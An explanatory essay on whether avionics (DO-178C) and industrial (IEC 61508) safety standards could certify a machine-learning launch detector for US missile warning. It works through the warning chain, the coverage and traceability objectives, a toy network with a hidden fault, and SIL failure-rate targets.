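# Whether avionics, industrial and nuclear safety standards can certify machine learning for missile warning

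## How missile warning works and what it means to certify its software

Missile warning means detecting missile launches and reporting them to the people who decide how to respond. In the United States, satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, ground radars track the missiles in flight, and a network of processing stations and command centres carries the results to national leaders. The network is called the Integrated Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment system (ITW/AA), and Canada shares in it. An intercontinental missile can reach North America in less than thirty minutes, so software does the first sorting of the sensor data.

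Engineers have traditionally written missile warning software as explicit rules. The US military and its contractors now want trained models to do some of the sorting. The most consequential would be a learned detector, a model that uses a decision rule fitted to data to decide whether sensor data show a missile launch. Aviation, heavy industry and nuclear power all have standards for deciding when software is fit for uses where failure can kill people, and the US military has its own rules for nuclear weapons. No public source records that anyone has certified a learned missile detector under any of them. Whether anyone could depends on the standards, but first on what the warning system does.

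### From launch to leader

The fullest public description of how US missile warning works is Strategic Instruction 534-16, issued in September 2011 by US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military command responsible for nuclear forces. STRATCOM released a redacted copy in 2018 under the Freedom of Information Act. Hayes (2026) analyzes the 111-page document in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* ("NUDET" is short for nuclear detonation) and warns that a newer instruction may have superseded it. Some of it is out of date. Its sensor list includes the Defense Support Program satellites, first launched in 1970. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the Space Force has retired the last two. Hayes thinks the basic architecture still holds, and more recent accounts describe much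 the same chain.

An intercontinental missile's exhaust plume is very hot, and infrared sensors in orbit detect it against the background of the Earth. Most of the current sensors belong to the Space-Based Infrared System, whose main satellites sit about 22,000 miles up and each watch one region continuously. *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, describes a newer constellation in low orbit whose satellites are to do the first processing steps on board. A processor picks out possible missiles in the raw infrared images and links these detections into two-dimensional tracks, which record position, motion and brightness. It then converts each track into a standard message for the ground. Picking out missiles is harder from low orbit because the satellite moves fast relative to the Earth, which makes the background clutter shift.

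For the high-orbit satellites, a control station at Buckley in Colorado combines the data into event reports. STRATCOM's instruction divides the job into three warning roles:

- *Detection* is identifying a launch or a nuclear explosion against noise such as aurora, solar glare and interference, and against the known population of satellites.
- *Discrimination* is working out, from features such as location and direction of flight, whether the event threatens the United States or its interests.
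- *Notification* is sending the result to command centres, by computer link or by voice, with the who, what, when and where.

Each role has an "anomalous report rate" tied to how well the system performs it. Operators can adjust the relationship, but according to the instruction, "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". This matters for certification because no setting eliminates both false alarms, which are reports of a launch or attack that did not occur, and missed detections, which are real launches or attacks that the system fails to report. Lowering the threshold for declaring a launch catches fainter missiles but also causes the system to report more glare.

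The same instruction requires strategic warning to be "timely, accurate, continuous, unambiguous". Hayes objects that real information is usually degraded, and that designing around unambiguous information is often misleading. "Unambiguous" also can't be tested until it is defined in numbers, such as a tolerable rate of false alarms. STRATCOM redacted even the ten performance measures it uses for theatre warning, the faster service for forces in the field.

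Missile warning systems generate an alert automatically when processed data meet a preset threshold, either by exceeding a certain heat signature or by fitting a ballistic trajectory, according to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*. They add that in the United States this happens only when at least two different and independent sensor systems have detected the threat. Confirming a launch with two physically different kinds of sensor, normally infrared and radar, is called dual phenomenology. Infrared sensors on satellites detect the missile in its boost phase, while the engines burn. Ground radars detect it later, in mid-course, from sites that include Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom, according to Cortino and Murphy (2026) in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*.

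For the first minutes of flight, infrared data may be all that is available, and the 2011 instruction allowed a sensor site to notify command centres based on its own detection. Saltini and colleagues' two-sensor rule therefore probably describes the step at which the system treats a launch as a confirmed threat, not the first message. Radar coverage is also limited. STRATCOM rated a sensor system "green" when it covered at least 75 percent of a threat area, so a green rating could still leave a quarter of the area without that kind of sensor.

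People carry out the next steps. In the 2011 arrangement, a missile and space cell correlates the reports and makes a recommendation to the commander of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian aerospace command. That commander judges whether North America is under attack and warns both governments. STRATCOM makes the assessment if the responsible command cannot. The assessment goes to the President, the Defense Secretary and the country's most senior military officer, among others. A learned detector would operate near the start of this process, with several human judgements between its output and any decision about weapons, but each of those judgements would rest partly on that output.

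### Where machine learning is now

The public record on machine learning in this chain is thin, and it mixes software in daily use with experiments and wish lists.

The best evidence that machine learning is in fielded use concerns FORGE, the Space Force's new ground system for processing infrared satellite data. On 23 September 2025 the 11th Space Warning Squadron at Buckley accepted the system's second delivery, which included new data-processing software. In the press release *Space Force Operationally Accepts SciTec's Revolutionary Missile Warning System*, an executive at the contractor, SciTec (2025), said the software was more sensitive because of image processing, signal detection and "AI/ML throughout the stack". The phrase does not specify whether a trained model decides that a launch has happened or only cleans up images for a conventional algorithm. Neither Space Systems Command,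 which bought the software, nor Space Operations Command, which uses it, mentioned AI in its announcement of the delivery.

By contrast, *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), published the same month, says that early-warning systems rely on rule-based AI to identify launches and trajectories, with human operators validating the output. Its source for this is a 2024 background paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which predates the FORGE delivery, so the two accounts do not strictly conflict. Mishra and Reiner also describe Pathfinder, a NORAD tool that fuses data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture for operators, which is a different job from declaring a launch. The evidence suggests that machine learning has probably entered the operational processing software,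 but outsiders cannot tell how much depends on it.

Testing has a longer and clearer history. The Space Force's development laboratory for infrared warning data, the OPIR (overhead persistent infrared) TAP Lab, was founded in 2016. Mönch's *USAF Looks to Improving Automated Target Recognition* recorded that the Air Force, before the Space Force existed, hired a company to develop machine learning there to detect targets and identify their type in real time. In Payload's *Space Force Turns to TAP Labs To Bridge Tech Gaps*, the lab's head, Major Ana Clark, described a more recent aim, a "virtual operator" that would remove low-priority events so that people could concentrate on the important ones. NSTXL's *SpEC Projects*, a 2024 review by a contracting organisation, listed a Space Force project on machine learning for detecting, tracking and characterising infrared events as "Under Evaluation".

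A more ambitious proposal came in September 2026, when the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, asked companies for software that would fuse video, satellite imagery, radar and intelligence reports into "confidence-scored alerts" about space and missile threats. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that the software must deliver results within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two, to either human analysts or "automated workflows". Nothing in the request ties the software to ITW/AA. STRATCOM's 2025 policy, which Mishra and Reiner quote, requires a person to stay involved in every step that is "critical to informing and executing" the President's decisions on nuclear use. Warning surely informs those decisions, so the policy would apply to such a tool if it ever fed ITW/AA.

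FORGE also changes how often the software is updated, which matters because a certificate normally covers one fixed version. DefenseScoop (2025) described a programme that delivers in increments, with an interim ground system to cover the first of the next-generation satellites. SciTec advertises the ability to "continuously deliver enhancements" into the live system.

### Coded rules and fitted numbers

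A simple coded detector might report a possible launch if a spot in the image is five times brighter than the background noise, stays that bright in four of five successive frames, and moves like a climbing rocket (the figures are invented). An engineer can explain why each condition is there and write a test for it. If the detector mistakes glare for a plume, someone can find the condition that let the glare through and change it.

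A learned detector also takes in images and produces a verdict, but nobody writes the conditions. Engineers choose a general formula *f* with a large number of adjustable numbers, written together as *θ*. They gather *N* examples, each an input *x* (say, a short run of infrared frames) with a label *y* that marks it as launch or no launch. A training program then searches for the values of *θ* that make the average error over the examples as small as it can:

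minimise over *θ*: (1/*N*) × Σ *L*( *f*(*xᵢ*; *θ*), *yᵢ* )

Here *L* is a penalty for each wrong or hesitant answer. After training, the engineers usually freeze *θ* and set a threshold *t*, and the detector reports a launch whenever *f*(*x*; *θ*) is greater than *t*. Raising *t* reduces false alarms but increases missed detections, the same trade-off as with the coded rule.

The detector's behaviour now lies in *θ* rather than in the code. The program that computes *f* is mostly multiplication and addition. It can be short, and it is the same whether *θ* makes an excellent detector or a useless one. Reading the code or testing every line therefore reveals little about which images will trigger a report. Engineers can also inspect the numbers in *θ*, but a single number rarely means anything alone.

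The training examples also serve as part of the requirement. Developers train a model because nobody can write down everything that distinguishes a missile plume from sunlight on high cloud. If the examples include no launches seen through a certain kind of weather, the detector has, in effect, no requirement for that weather, whatever the contract promises. Missile warning makes this worse, because real launches of the most important kinds are rare and the data are secret. The TAP Lab therefore gives developers unclassified synthetic data, but a detector trained on simulated plumes inherits the assumptions built into the simulator. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, faces the same difficulty with weapons generally. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says that live testing across all combat scenarios "is simply not feasible" and that testers must check simulations rigorously against physical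 tests.

Unlike coded rules, a trained network lacks a short set of reasons that lets an engineer predict its answer for an input nobody has tried. Mishra and Reiner put deterministic systems, in which the same input always produces the same output, in their own category and give rule-based systems as an example. But a trained network whose numbers are frozen can be deterministic too, and it may give the same wrong answer every time. The difference between rules and networks is also one of degree, since engineers have always tuned the thresholds in coded rules to data, though a person can still check a rule with three tuned thresholds.

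### The vocabulary of assurance

*Verification* means checking that a product meets its written specification. For warning software, this could mean testing that a message leaves the processor within two seconds of a track crossing the threshold. *Validation* means checking that the specification suits the real job. A detector could meet its specification in full and still fail validation because the specification doesn't account for solar glare at a certain angle. The two overlap for a learned detector because part of its specification is a set of examples.

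*Assurance* is documented grounds for confidence that a system will do what is required of it. For the glare filter, this means test records, analyses and reviews that an outsider could examine before trusting it. *Certification* is a formal decision by an authorised body that a system meets stated requirements. The term is already used in missile warning, where a STRATCOM office certified the satellites' data for use in ITW/AA in 2011. Who approves changes to such systems is a separate and complicated question.

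Standards also sort failures by cause, because different causes need different remedies. A *random hardware failure* comes from physical wear. Engineers can't predict when one will happen, but they can estimate how often, and spare parts are a good remedy. Hayes recounts that ageing fans at STRATCOM's old headquarters quit and caught fire about once a month until 2010.

A *systematic failure* comes from a fault in specification, design or procedure, and recurs whenever the same conditions recur. The 2011 warning network sends each event report over both a fast link and a slower, hardier one, and software at the receiving end deletes the duplicate. If that software matched one type of message incorrectly, every launch reported in that type of message would appear as two, and a spare computer running the same software would make the same mistake. A learned detector's errors are also mostly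 systematic, and nobody has a list of the conditions that trigger them.

A *common-cause failure* makes several supposedly independent channels fail together. Two burst water pipes at the same headquarters, in December 2010 and January 2011, caused significant system outages and displaced staff for several days. Backup equipment does not help if the same flood reaches it. Dual phenomenology is the warning system's main defence against such failures, since glare that causes a false reading in an infrared sensor does not affect a radar. Machine learning could weaken that defence even if the sensors stayed the same, because a single error could reach both channels if one model fused the infrared and radar data, or if two models were trained on data from the same flawed simulator.

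### Four sets of rules

Four established regimes offer ways to control such failures. DO-178C, the standard for software on civil aircraft, grades software from A to E by the worst effect its failure could have, and demands more evidence the worse that effect is. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, has four safety integrity levels, each of which sets a target failure rate and how rigorous development must be. Nuclear power regulators have their own rules for the computers that protect reactors. US nuclear surety rules, the only ones of the four written for nuclear weapons, cover the weapons' safety, security and control, including the software that handles the signals to ready or launch them.

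## What the avionics software standard DO-178C asks and where a trained network fails it

Aircraft makers follow DO-178C to show regulators that their software is fit to fly. It comes from RTCA, a US standards body, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The first version appeared in 1982, and the two bodies finished the current one in 2011. A related standard, DO-278A, covers some ground systems for air traffic. Neither covers missile warning, but a military authority that wanted to certify a machine-learning detector could adopt their requirements.

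A trained network can meet many of DO-178C's demands, but it can't meet a few of them, and meeting some of the others reveals nothing about its behaviour.

### From hazard to objectives

The process begins with a safety assessment, in which engineers list the ways a function could fail and grade each failure by its worst effect. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) did this in *ML meets aerospace* for a small network that identifies which lamp someone has connected to an aircraft's lighting controller. Getting the lamp's colour wrong has no safety effect, but mistaking another device for a lamp could start a fire, which counts as catastrophic.

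The worst effect of a failure determines a safety target for the aircraft and a design assurance level (DAL) for the software. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance on large aircraft from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, gives the targets. A catastrophic failure must have an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) or less per flight hour, and no single failure may cause it. The DAL determines how many of DO-178C's objectives the developers must satisfy. The table's counts of objectives come from Rapita Systems, which sells software testing tools.

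| Level | Worst effect of failure | Aircraft-level target per flight hour | DO-178C objectives | Strictest structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less | 71 | Modified condition/decision |
| B | Hazardous: a few serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ or less | 69 | Decision |
| C | Major: significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less | 62 | Statement |
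| D | Minor: slight loss of safety margin | 10⁻³ or less, with no calculation required | 26 | None |
| E | No safety effect | None | 0 | None |

The probabilities apply to failures of the aircraft's systems, and DO-178C assigns no failure rate to software at any level. Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C* explains that there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for the design errors behind systematic failures. The industry instead requires developers to follow a process meant to find and remove those errors. Nobody quantifies how much safer the extra objectives at the higher levels make the software.

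A regulator therefore can't fairly reject a learned detector just because its makers haven't demonstrated a 10⁻⁹ failure rate, since the makers of conventional flight software haven't either. The makers of conventional software have completed DO-178C's objectives, so the case for a network depends on whether meeting them provides as much assurance about a network.

*Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, reconstructed the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit. It found that the standard is meant to show only that software is correct with respect to its requirements, and relies on the separate safety assessment to make those requirements safe. It also found that the standard rarely explains why a given set of objectives is enough. The committee that wrote it had broadly agreed on the objectives but not on the reasons for them. Without those reasons, it is difficult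 to say what other evidence could replace an objective that a network can't meet.

### Requirements and traceability

High-level requirements describe what the software must do. From Level C upward, developers must also write low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write code without further information. Traceability is a documented two-way link between each requirement and its design, code and tests. In a coded detector, a requirement to ignore brief flashes might lead to one condition, one line of code and a few tests. An engineer can trace that line back to the requirement to find out why it is there.

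A learned detector can have proper high-level requirements, such as "Report a launch within two seconds", that someone can review and test. The trouble starts with the low-level requirements. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a network's intended behaviour emerges from training rather than from "shall" statements.

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, propose a formal way to fill the gap by treating the trained model itself as the low-level requirements. A programmer can write code from the model because it is a list of simple arithmetic operations with every number supplied. DO-331, the standard's supplement on model-based development, already allows a similar arrangement. A reviewer can then check the code against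 the model, which would catch errors such as a mistyped weight.

But the check shows only that the aircraft carries the network that came out of training. It doesn't link the numbers to the high-level requirements. Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to match individual weights to functions, and conclude that the traceability objectives "are not achievable for an ML model".

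Developers might try to classify the weights as data instead. DO-178C has a category for files, such as configuration tables, that change what a program does without changing its code. Developers must verify all the behaviour that such a file produces. Dmitriev and colleagues think this is practical for a small table but impossible for a large network.

The standard also requires designers to report any requirements they add during development, called "derived" requirements, to the safety engineers, who check whether these create new hazards. A network may acquire comparable behaviour in training, such as reliance on a flaw in one sensor, but its designers can't report behaviour they don't know about.

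### What structural coverage measures

Structural coverage measures how much of a program's code and logic the tests have exercised. Developers write tests from the requirements and then look for code that the tests missed. A missed line can reveal a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that nobody asked for.

Suppose that a coded detector reports a launch if a spot is bright *and* steady *and* climbing. The three measures of coverage require different numbers of tests:

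- *Statement coverage* means that the tests execute every statement. One test is enough, with all three conditions true.
- *Decision coverage* means that every decision comes out both true and false, which takes two tests.
- *Modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC) means that the tests show each condition changing the outcome on its own. This takes four tests, one with every condition true and three with a different condition false each time.

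After those four tests, the tester knows that each of the detector's three reasons has an effect.

The next example is a tiny network for the same job, with invented weights. Its two inputs, brightness and rate of climb, are both on a scale from 0 to 1. It has two hidden neurons and one output.

```c
static const float W[2][2] = {{1.0f, 1.0f}, {1.0f, 0.0f}};
static const float B[2]    = {-1.0f, -0.9f};
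static const float V[2]    = {1.0f, -10.0f};

int launch(float bright, float climb)
{
    float score = 0.0f;
    for (int i = 0; i < 2; i++) {
        float h = W[i][0] * bright + W[i][1] * climb + B[i];
        if (h < 0.0f)
            h = 0.0f;
        score += V[i] * h;
    }
    return score > 0.2f;
}
```

Each hidden neuron adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with zero. The function reports a launch if the final score is above 0.2.

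Suppose the first test uses brightness 0.8 and climb 0.9. The first neuron gives 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7. The second gives 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, which the code replaces with 0. The score is 0.7, so the function reports a launch. This test alone executes every statement. A second test with both inputs at 0.1 gives a score of 0 and no report. Across the two tests, every decision has been both true and false. Because each decision contains only one condition, the tests also achieve full MC/DC, the coverage measure for Level A.

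The detector passes both tests but has a serious fault. The second neuron switches on above a brightness of 0.9, and as brightness rises, its weight of −10 soon cancels the first neuron's output. At a brightness of 1.0, the score equals the climb rate minus 1, which is never above zero, so the detector misses every missile of that brightness. Training could produce such a weight if the brightest objects in the examples were mostly glare.

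A programmer who wrote a similar fault as a rule would have needed a separate line for it, such as "if brightness is above 0.96, return no launch". Neither test would have executed that return, so someone would have had to explain why it was not covered. In the network, the fault is in the number −10. Changing that number to 0 removes the fault, but coverage is 100 percent with either value.

Larger networks have the same problem. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an earlier paper on testing deep learning systems, in which "a single randomly picked test input was able to achieve 100% code coverage". They conclude that developers can meet the structural coverage objectives for a network, but that the result is generally not representative. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) warns more broadly that existing standards may not serve "the actual intent of certification" even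 where they apply.

One remedy is to test every possible input. If the inputs above vary in steps of 0.01, there are only 10,201 combinations, and a laptop would find the fault at once. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues that exhaustive testing satisfies the coverage requirements because it checks the network against a formal specification for every valid input. The method needs a set of inputs small enough to list and a specification that determines whether each output is acceptable, and an infrared detector meets neither requirement. An image patch of just 16 by 16 pixels, with 4,096 possible brightness levels per pixel, can take about 10⁹²⁵ forms, and nobody can specify which of them show a missile.

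### Repeatable answers without reasons

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that networks also violate the standard because the same input may produce different outputs. That is true of models that choose their output partly at random, as chatbots usually do. But a detector with frozen weights gives the same output for the same input if its hardware does the arithmetic the same way each time. Engineers can repeat a test on such a detector, reproduce a failure and keep the weights under the same version control as the code. Dmitriev and colleagues found that networks can satisfy the objectives for planning, configuration management and quality assurance at every level.

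*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* is more convincing when it quotes an earlier study's description of the link between a network's requirements and its implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic". A repeatable test shows how the network responds to one input, and the engineer needs some reason to believe that nearby inputs will give similar results. A model isn't guaranteed to respond consistently to similar inputs, although Bezzecchi and colleagues offer reassurance that it does. For example, at a climb rate of 0.9, the small detector reports an object of brightness 0.96 but not one of 0.97.

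A coded threshold also has a sharp edge, but somebody chose where to put it and could write down why. An engineer can work out the edge in the small network from its nine numbers, including the threshold, but can't explain the edge in a large network by reading its millions of numbers.

### Dead code and tools

DO-178C also requires developers to remove dead code, which is code that no operating configuration can execute and no requirement explains. Structural coverage helps them find it. A network passes this check almost automatically because the same few lines of code serve every neuron. If no valid input ever raises a neuron above zero, that neuron is effectively dead, but its arithmetic still runs every time and so counts as covered. Engineers can find such neurons by other means and remove them, but that doesn't fix an active neuron with an unwanted effect, like the second one in the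 example.

The rules for tools raise a different difficulty. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) describes development tools as those that can introduce errors into airborne software, such as compilers and code generators. A program that trains a network fits this description. According to *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021), developers can either verify what such a tool produces or *qualify* the tool, which means building a case under a companion standard, DO-330, that it is dependable. Qualification applies to one specific use, so a team can't simply carry it over to the next project.

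Either option can work for a tool that converts a finished network into C, since engineers can run the original and converted versions on the same inputs and compare the answers. Verifying the training program's output means verifying the weights, which is the problem the developers already had. Qualifying the training program would show that it correctly minimises error over the examples it receives, but a program with no bugs could still produce the −10 if the examples were poor.

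### The Statement of Concerns

The industry reviewed these problems itself in *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems: Statement of Concerns* (AIR6988), which SAE International, an engineering standards body, published in April 2021. The report, by a joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE, compares the standards for aerospace software, hardware and systems with the usual way of developing machine learning.

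Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* reports that the committee's report found existing standards inadequate and concluded that the industry will have to develop new means of compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarize the conclusion more mildly, saying that traditional methods are not sufficient *on their own*, which leaves DO-178C in place for the code and calls for something extra for the model. According to the rationale SAE International published, the committee's task was to understand "how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used", so it did not start from a neutral position. The report is therefore better evidence of where the gaps are than of whether a determined developer could work around them.

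Bezzecchi and colleagues list several concerns that match the failures above. A model defined by data doesn't fit the usual practices for capturing requirements, tracing them and representing the design explicitly. Unintended behaviour is hard to predict or detect with conventional verification, and designers may be unable to interpret what the model does.

The concern about training data is different, because DO-178C has no objective on it for a network to fail. The standard does not require a set of examples to be complete, correct and representative.

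The committee was also concerned about connecting networks to conventional software, which has to allow for the uncertainty in a network's output. In missile warning, a learned detector might pass a score of 0.7 to the software that compares infrared and radar reports. That software shouldn't treat the score as a 70 percent chance of a launch unless someone has checked that about 70 percent of detections with that score are real launches.

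The joint committee has since been writing a standard for machine learning, and regulators have issued guidance of their own.

### The case for Level D

Dmitriev and colleagues nevertheless argue that a network can satisfy the existing standards in full at Level D. They went through each objective, assuming that training ends before the system enters service. The developers write ordinary requirements first and train the model to meet them. The software team then receives the finished model as its low-level requirements.

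That last step matters most, because Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, source code or structural coverage. The problems of traceability and coverage therefore affect only objectives that don't apply. Nine of the standard's 43 verification objectives apply at Level D. Dmitriev and colleagues set aside two of these, which deal with data files and with keeping software of different levels apart. The other seven can be met without understanding how the program works inside. They require developers to review the written requirements and to test the finished program against them, in normal and abnormal conditions and on the computer that will run it.

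The argument holds if its assumptions are true, but it depends on Level D requiring little. Conventional software at Level D is also largely a black box to the regulator, who accepts this because a failure would have at most a minor effect.

Later practice partly supports this conclusion. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has agreed to a means of compliance for a Level D network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, developed the network. But Collins also gave the FAA a description of the network's intended operating conditions and an account of how the company collected and prepared the training data. DO-178C requires neither, so the agreement relied on more than the standard's 26 objectives for Level D.

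Level C raises the number of objectives to 62 and adds the ones that a network can't meet. Dmitriev's group later attempted that level with a network that reads runway signs. The European regulator has said that it will not at first accept networks at Levels A or B. A learned detector's chances of meeting DO-178C therefore depend heavily on its level, which is hard to assign when the software advises the people who make the decisions.

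Even at Level D, the quality of the tests depends on how well the tester knows where the limits lie. A tester working from written requirements would normally try the extremes of each input, including a brightness of 1.0, and so would catch the fault in the small detector. An infrared image has no such short list of extremes, so the tester would have to think of the particular combination of cloud, sun angle and missile that the network gets wrong.

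## What IEC 61508 safety integrity levels would mean for a missile detector

IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that keep industrial plant and machinery safe, such as a controller that shuts down a reactor when the pressure gets too high. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the first edition in 1998 and the current one in 2010. In the 1980s many engineers questioned whether programmable controllers could replace hardwired relays in safety systems, because software was harder to verify and its faults could stay hidden until particular conditions triggered them (Lundteigen, *Functional Safety*, 2026). People now raise much the same objections to learned detectors.

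Unlike DO-178C, IEC 61508 assigns failure rates to its safety integrity levels. These rates help specify how reliable a missile warning system should be, but they are much less useful for showing that a learned detector is that reliable.

### Calculated rates and prescribed techniques

IEC 61508 grades *safety functions*, which are specific protective actions such as closing a valve when a tank overfills. Engineers assign each function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, based on how much risk it has to remove. Developers handle random hardware failures and systematic faults differently.

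They calculate the effect of random hardware failures from records of how often similar parts break. Suppose a single processor suffers dangerous, unnoticed failures at a rate of *λ* per hour, and technicians test it fully every *T* hours. A failure lasts half the test interval on average, so the average probability of failure on demand (PFD) is about

PFD ≈ *λT*/2

With an invented *λ* of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and a yearly test (every 8,760 hours), the PFD is 0.0088, which falls within SIL 2. Testing monthly reduces the PFD to 0.00073, which falls within SIL 3, although the processor fails just as often.

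For systematic faults, which include all software faults, developers follow tables of techniques instead of making such a calculation. The tables become stricter at higher SILs. Lundteigen's summary of one table shows that the standard highly recommends a strongly typed programming language at every SIL, but automated checks of error-prone language features only at SIL 3 and 4. The grade the software earns this way is called its *systematic capability*.

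The probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the third edition. The draft nevertheless allows developers to claim the target failure rate for a function if they have met all the requirements. A SIL 3 claim therefore means that the developers used the techniques that experienced engineers consider adequate for that rate, not that anyone has measured how often the software fails.

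A SIL also applies to a whole function, from sensor to final action. It would therefore apply to the missile warning function, not to the learned detector within it, though the detector could have a systematic capability.

### Missed attacks and false alarms in numbers

IEC 61508 measures failure differently depending on how often a function has to act. For a *low-demand* function, which acts less than once a year on average, it uses the probability of failure on demand (PFD). For a *high-demand* function, which acts at least once a year, or a *continuous* one, which operates all the time, it uses the number of dangerous failures per hour.

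Reporting a missile attack on North America is a low-demand function, so a missed attack is a failure on demand. A false alarm can happen at any time, so it is a continuous-mode failure. A rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour means one false alarm every 11.4 years on average.

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Attacks missed | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
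| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

The Defense Support Program satellites served for about 56 years. Over that long, a warning system that only just met SIL 1 would produce about five false alarms, and one that only just met SIL 4 would have about a 1 in 200 chance of producing any. IEC 61508 doesn't specify which level a function needs, and false alarms and missed launches could have different levels.

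The definition of the function matters as much as its SIL. Suppose the function is to report *every* launch, including space launches and tests, and that the satellites see 500 a year (an invented figure). That makes it a high-demand function, for which SIL 1 allows one missed launch every 11.4 years, or one in 5,700. SIL 1 allows one miss in ten for a low-demand function. A contractor could therefore make the requirement more than 500 times easier, without changing the SIL, by redefining the function so that it counts as low-demand.

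The hourly rates look even more demanding when converted into errors per image. At one image a second, a detector examines 3,600 images an hour, so even the least strict SIL 1 rate allows only one false alarm in 360 million images. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) contrasts SIL targets with the best image classifiers, which made about one error in 100 on a standard test. That comparison is somewhat unfair to a missile detector, which chooses between only two answers and can wait for several images before reporting. If errors in successive images were independent, five in a row at that rate would occur only once in 10 billion tries, but sunlight that looks like a plume in one image will probably still look like one a second later.

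### Why a learned detector's errors are systematic

Part of IEC 61508's definition of a systematic failure is that only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or similar factors can remove it. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually known as TR 5469, uses the same definition. It fits a frozen network well. If a certain mix of cloud and sunlight makes the detector miss a plume, only retraining or replacing the detector will fix the failure.

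Suppose those conditions hold 1 percent of the time. The detector's average PFD is then 0.01, the same as that of a processor that is broken 1 percent of the time. But the remedies that work for the processor do nothing for the detector:

- A second processor that fails independently reduces the PFD to 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. A second copy of the detector leaves it at 0.01, because both copies miss the same launches.
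- More frequent testing shortens the time for which a processor stays broken. The detector's fault was there on the first day, and repeating the same tests won't reveal it.

The average also hides how the misses cluster. If ten missiles rise through the same cloud, the detector may miss all ten.

Some safety engineers would still put such errors in the hardware calculation. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that machine learning is a form of statistical fitting, so its errors should use up part of the budget for dangerous random failures. If a function were allowed 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, for example, its designers might allot half of that rate to the hardware and half to the model. Braband worked for Siemens Mobility and Schäbe for the certification company TÜV Rheinland, so both have dealt with real safety assessments. Under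 their proposal, engineers would try to estimate the model's failure rate instead of having to produce a model with no significant design faults, which nobody can do.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) applies a similar idea to a network that detects runway signs. It acknowledges that the network is deterministic and its behaviour systematic, but treats the images as random draws from everything the aircraft might see, so that each image has a fixed probability of a miss. It also describes the worst case, in which the network misses the sign throughout a sequence of images. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) rejects this approach for software, because it considers measuring software safety through random failures "technically infeasible" and unhelpful for finding the design faults that cause the failures.

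The statistical approach is coherent because the conditions a detector encounters can vary randomly even though the network itself does not. But the resulting probability describes the detector and its surroundings together. If a satellite moves to an orbit where the troublesome light occurs 5 percent of the time, the PFD rises from 0.01 to 0.05 although the detector is unchanged. Aircraft operators can photograph runway signs in ordinary conditions every day, but nobody can sample missile attacks, and an attacker can choose the conditions. IEC 61508 requires hazard analysis for this problem but leaves the protective measures to other standards. Even without an attacker, the evidence for SIL 1 would require three million hours of failure-free operation, or about 340 years, according to Braband and Schäbe. An estimated error rate can help a buyer choose between detectors, but adding it to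 a hardware failure rate would make the total seem more precise than it is.

### Artificial intelligence in the 2010 edition

The 2010 edition's table of software architecture techniques lists "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, the standard makes no recommendation for or against the technique at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" at every higher level. The post applies the entry to AI in general.

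Braband and Schäbe read the entry more narrowly. Elsewhere, the standard describes AI that helps to forecast and correct faults in a running system, using rules that engineers can derive from the specification. Such a program might alter a control system after a fault and so make it unpredictable. On their reading, the entry doesn't cover a network that detects launches, because detection is the system's main job. This fits the text better, since a learned detector has no rules derivable from a specification.

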